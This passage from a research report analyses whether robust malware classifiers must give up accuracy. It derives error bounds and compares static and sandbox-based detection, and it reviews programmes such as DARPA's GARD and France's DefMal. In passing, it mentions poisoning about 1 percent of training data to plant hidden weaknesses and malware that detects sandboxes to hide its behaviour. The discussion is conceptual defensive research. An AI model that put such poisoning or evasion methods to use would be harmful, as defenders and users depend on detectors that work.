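### A lower bound for every detector

A lower bound on S would show that no detector can avoid the trade-off. Suppose malicious and legitimate programs are equally common, and researchers collect n of each at random. Let V be the lowest sum of clean and robust error that any classifier reaches on this sample. A minimum-cut calculation like the one for the best closed rule can find V.

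Like the lowest robust error on a sample, V is on average no higher than the true minimum. Replacing one program changes V by at most 1/n, so V is unlikely to be far above its average. Researchers then need only two existing detectors, tested on programs that played no part in their training. Let U be the clean error of the more accurate one and U_A the certified robust error of the more robust one. Then, with 95 percent confidence,

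S ≥ V − U − U_A − margin

where the margin is about 1.3 percentage points for 100,000 programs of each class and 0.4 points for a million. In the first two-feature example, V would be about 30 percent, U 10 percent and U_A 15 percent. With 100,000 programs of each class, researchers could conclude that S is at least about 3.7 points.

If the right-hand side is above zero, they have established a trade-off. Otherwise they have learned little, because V, like the earlier estimates of overlap, can be close to zero when there are thousands of features, even if the classes overlap completely. Using fewer features would raise V, but the bound would then cover only detectors limited to those features. The margin also assumes that the programs are independent draws, whereas malware collections contain many near-copies, which make the effective sample smaller.

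### A certified detector that reaches the bound

An upper bound on S needs only one good detector. If a closed rule has an error of e, with or without an attack, the cost of robustness is at most

e − r

If the detector's error e equals the Bayes rule's error r, there is no trade-off. Researchers would not know r exactly, but they may not need to. A certified detector with an error of 0.5 percent would show that robustness lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even if r is zero.

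If there is a trade-off, the programme would have to find a detector whose shortfall is close to the lower bound on S. Researchers would then know about how large the loss must be and have a detector that loses little more than that. A wide gap between the detector's shortfall and the lower bound would leave the question open, since the detector might be poor or the bound might be too low.

Current certificates are far from this goal. The valid ones described earlier either cover only limited changes to a file's bytes or apply to monotone detectors that recognise much less unaltered malware than ordinary detectors do.

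### Data and computation

A good detector may exist without anyone being able to find it. For a tolerance ε, let n(ε) be the number of programs and T(ε) the number of computing steps a learner needs to produce, with 95 percent probability, a detector whose shortfall is at most S + ε. The research programme would succeed if it showed that both numbers are practical for a useful ε, such as one percentage point. It would fail if someone proved that every learner needs far more programs or steps than is practical. Hardness results for artificial tasks show that this can happen. If it happened for malware detection, defenders would face a trade-off in practice even if S were zero.

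A small case shows what a positive result could look like. Suppose a detector uses nine yes-or-no features that attackers can switch on but not off. These features have 512 combinations, which allow 2⁵¹² possible rules, but only about 2.9 × 10⁴¹ of them are closed. By a standard statistical bound, about two million programs are enough to find a closed rule within one percentage point of the best one, with 95 percent confidence. The same guarantee for unrestricted rules takes about seven million, so requiring robustness reduces the data needed in this case. A minimum cut over 512 combinations is quick to compute, but the number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so a detector with thousands of features would need a different method.

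These figures are for training data that attackers have not tampered with. Hoffman warns that altering 1 percent of the training samples may be enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model. He also cites a case where someone uploaded mutated ransomware to VirusTotal, possibly to corrupt the data that antivirus companies share. A learning guarantee for malware classifiers would have to hold even when attackers supply a stated share of the training examples.

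### Stability over time

Let η be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any set of programs. If the permitted changes stay the same, no classifier's clean or robust risk can move by more than η, and S can move by at most 4η. This guarantee is too weak for malware, because new families appear every month and even a 1 percent shift could move S by four percentage points.

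No comparable limit exists when attackers learn a new kind of change, such as removing s in the first two-feature example, because robust accuracy can immediately fall sharply.

Researchers would therefore have to measure stability directly. They could publish their bounds and their certified detector, then repeat the measurements every few months on new programs and newly observed changes. The results would be stable if the bounds still held after, say, a year. If the bounds failed sooner, how long they lasted would indicate how often defenders must repeat the work.

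A certificate for one version of a detector may not cover the next version after retraining. Monotone designs largely avoid this problem because retraining changes the network's weights but not the restriction on them, so the guarantee still holds as long as attackers still cannot lower the features.

### Refuting a trade-off and establishing one

One certified detector that matches the best possible clean accuracy would refute the trade-off for the programs and changes it covers. Proving that a trade-off exists is harder, because it requires a bound that holds for every possible detector.

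Broken defences cannot provide that bound. Hoffman cites a 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 defences presented at leading conferences, even though their developers had tested them against repeated attacks. The study showed that those 13 were weaker than their developers believed, but another defence could still have been both accurate and robust. A successful attack can also reveal a change missing from the model of permitted changes. That helps correct the model, but it does not show how well the best possible detector could perform.

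Good benchmark results cannot refute a trade-off, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A benchmark in which every hardened detector loses accuracy does not establish a trade-off either, because it covers only the detectors entered in it.

Researchers should also decide in advance how large a loss matters. If the lower bound on S were 0.1 points and a certified detector came close to that bound, the trade-off would be real, but few defenders would notice it.

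### Static analysis, running the program, and both

The answer depends on φ(z), what the detector observes, so it can differ between kinds of detector. Suppose the detector in the first two-feature example also uses a sandbox, which reveals harmful behaviour in 90 percent of malware and in no legitimate program. The remaining malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and, if so, does nothing harmful, whatever its values of s and g. Attackers can add this check to any malware.

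| What the detector observes | Best clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and g | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Behaviour in the sandbox | 95% | 50% | none |
| Both | 98.1% | 85% | 4.1 points |
| Both, if malware cannot detect the sandbox | 100% | 100% | none |

The behaviour-only detector has no trade-off, because flagging visible harmful behaviour is best for both accuracy and robustness. But it is no better than guessing once all malware checks for the sandbox. The combined detector is much better under attack but has a trade-off, because its designer must choose how much weight to give g when a program does nothing harmful in the sandbox.

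More information never lowers the best possible clean or robust accuracy, because a detector can ignore it. But it can change how much clean accuracy a detector must give up to be robust. A result about static classifiers therefore cannot settle whether a product that also runs programs faces the same trade-off.

Hoffman argues that a classifier does not have to detect every attack if other tools catch the ones it misses. He says the attacks researchers demonstrate rarely threaten real systems, because the altered malware stops working or another tool catches it. For a product that combines several tools, f should therefore be the verdict of the whole product, and A(z) should include changes that affect any part of it.

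### What existing programmes set out to do

Several government programmes and proposals overlap with these needs, but none explicitly aims to find a lower bound on how much accuracy a malware detector must lose to be robust.

| Programme | Systems it covers | Required results it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's recommendations | Machine learning for cyber defence | Model of changes, certificates, stability | Policy advice from 2021 |
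| GARD | Models for images, audio and video | Performance bounds, computing needs | Past its planned end |
| AI Quantified | Generative AI | Performance guarantees | Second phase, if on schedule |
| DefMal | Malware | Model of changes, certified detector | Under way |

In his CSET brief, Hoffman asks for realistic threat models for each security application, which should separate attackers who can probe a deployed system from those who can learn about it only indirectly. He also wants ways to certify "global" robustness properties that remain valid while a model keeps learning. Chen and colleagues take a step in this direction with properties that cover every possible input, although their verification must be repeated each time the classifier is retrained.

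Hoffman's third research priority is system-level defence, such as detecting attempts to probe a model and preventing it from leaking information. These measures can make it harder for attackers to find changes that fool the model, but they do not raise robust accuracy, which also counts changes that no attacker could find. Hoffman largely takes the trade-off as given and concentrates on managing it, so he does not call for measuring the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

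*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) called for proposals for a research programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The programme was planned to run for 48 months from December 2019. The call asked theorists for defences with performance bounds that depend on the threat and the available resources, and for conclusions about which scenarios can be defended at all. A conclusion that no defence can succeed in some scenario would have been the kind of lower bound malware research needs. But the call concerned images, audio and video, and the tests were to use only published attacks.

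GARD's main measure of success divides the accuracy that a defence restores by the accuracy that the attack removed. In the first two-feature example, the attack lowers the Bayes rule's accuracy from 90 to 45 percent, and the best robust rule restores it to 85 percent, for a score of 40/45, or about 0.89. GARD's target for its final phase was above 0.95, which no detector could reach in this example. DARPA acknowledges that scores may vary with how defensible a scenario is, but one cannot tell from the score alone whether a defence is weak or the task is impossible.

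The outputs highlighted in DARPA's *GARD* are a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset of physical attacks on object detectors, and training material. The list includes no theorem, but it is probably not a full record of the theorists' work, since the call required them to write papers. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

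DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) is closer in method but further away in subject. It sets out to test whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what generative AI models will and will not do. It covers single problems, classes of problems, and the choice of model design for a class. For single problems, the theory must predict test results to within 5 percent. For a detector that is 95 percent accurate, that would allow an error of nearly five percentage points, about as large as all the accuracy lost to robustness in the first two-feature example.

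The call planned two phases of 18 months and told applicants to budget from January 2025, so the second phase should have begun in July 2026. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract to build software that tests the theorists' performance bounds on full-scale models. Such bounds might eventually help with certificates and estimating how much data a learner needs. But a guarantee about one model's performance does not limit what other models could achieve.

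A newer American programme focuses more on attackers who adapt. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), written with the National Science Foundation and a federal AI standards centre, calls for formal lists of what attackers can do, benchmarks with realistic threats, and protection for systems that learn continuously from data attackers may have altered. These aims concern the model of permitted changes and stability. A revised list of challenges from GovSignals, which hosts the programme's website, adds a research area on whether trust in a system remains justified as conditions change.

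France's DefMal is the only one of these programmes devoted to malware. The Université de Lorraine leads the six-year project, which is part of a 65-million-euro national cybersecurity programme running from 2022 to 2029, according to CNRS's *Renforcer la cybersécurité pour permettre la souveraineté numérique* (2026). DefMal's *The project* (2023) lists broad aims, including better ways to understand, detect and investigate malware, a study of the criminal economy behind it, and closer links with companies.

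The DefMal project's third annual review (Marion 2025, in *Défense contre les programmes malveillants*) lists protecting detectors against disguised malware among the year's results. DefMal's grant also supported Gimenez and colleagues, who use an ordering of programs and monotone detectors to address both the model of permitted changes and the certified detector. They do not bound the accuracy of the best robust detector. They plan to extend their framework to detectors that run programs.

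DefMal may also help show which changes real attackers make. The programme for its October 2026 workshop includes a talk on how often Windows malware uses evasion techniques that hide its actions or origin, and how well those techniques work. Researchers could use such measurements to check whether a proposed list of permitted changes omits something attackers already do.
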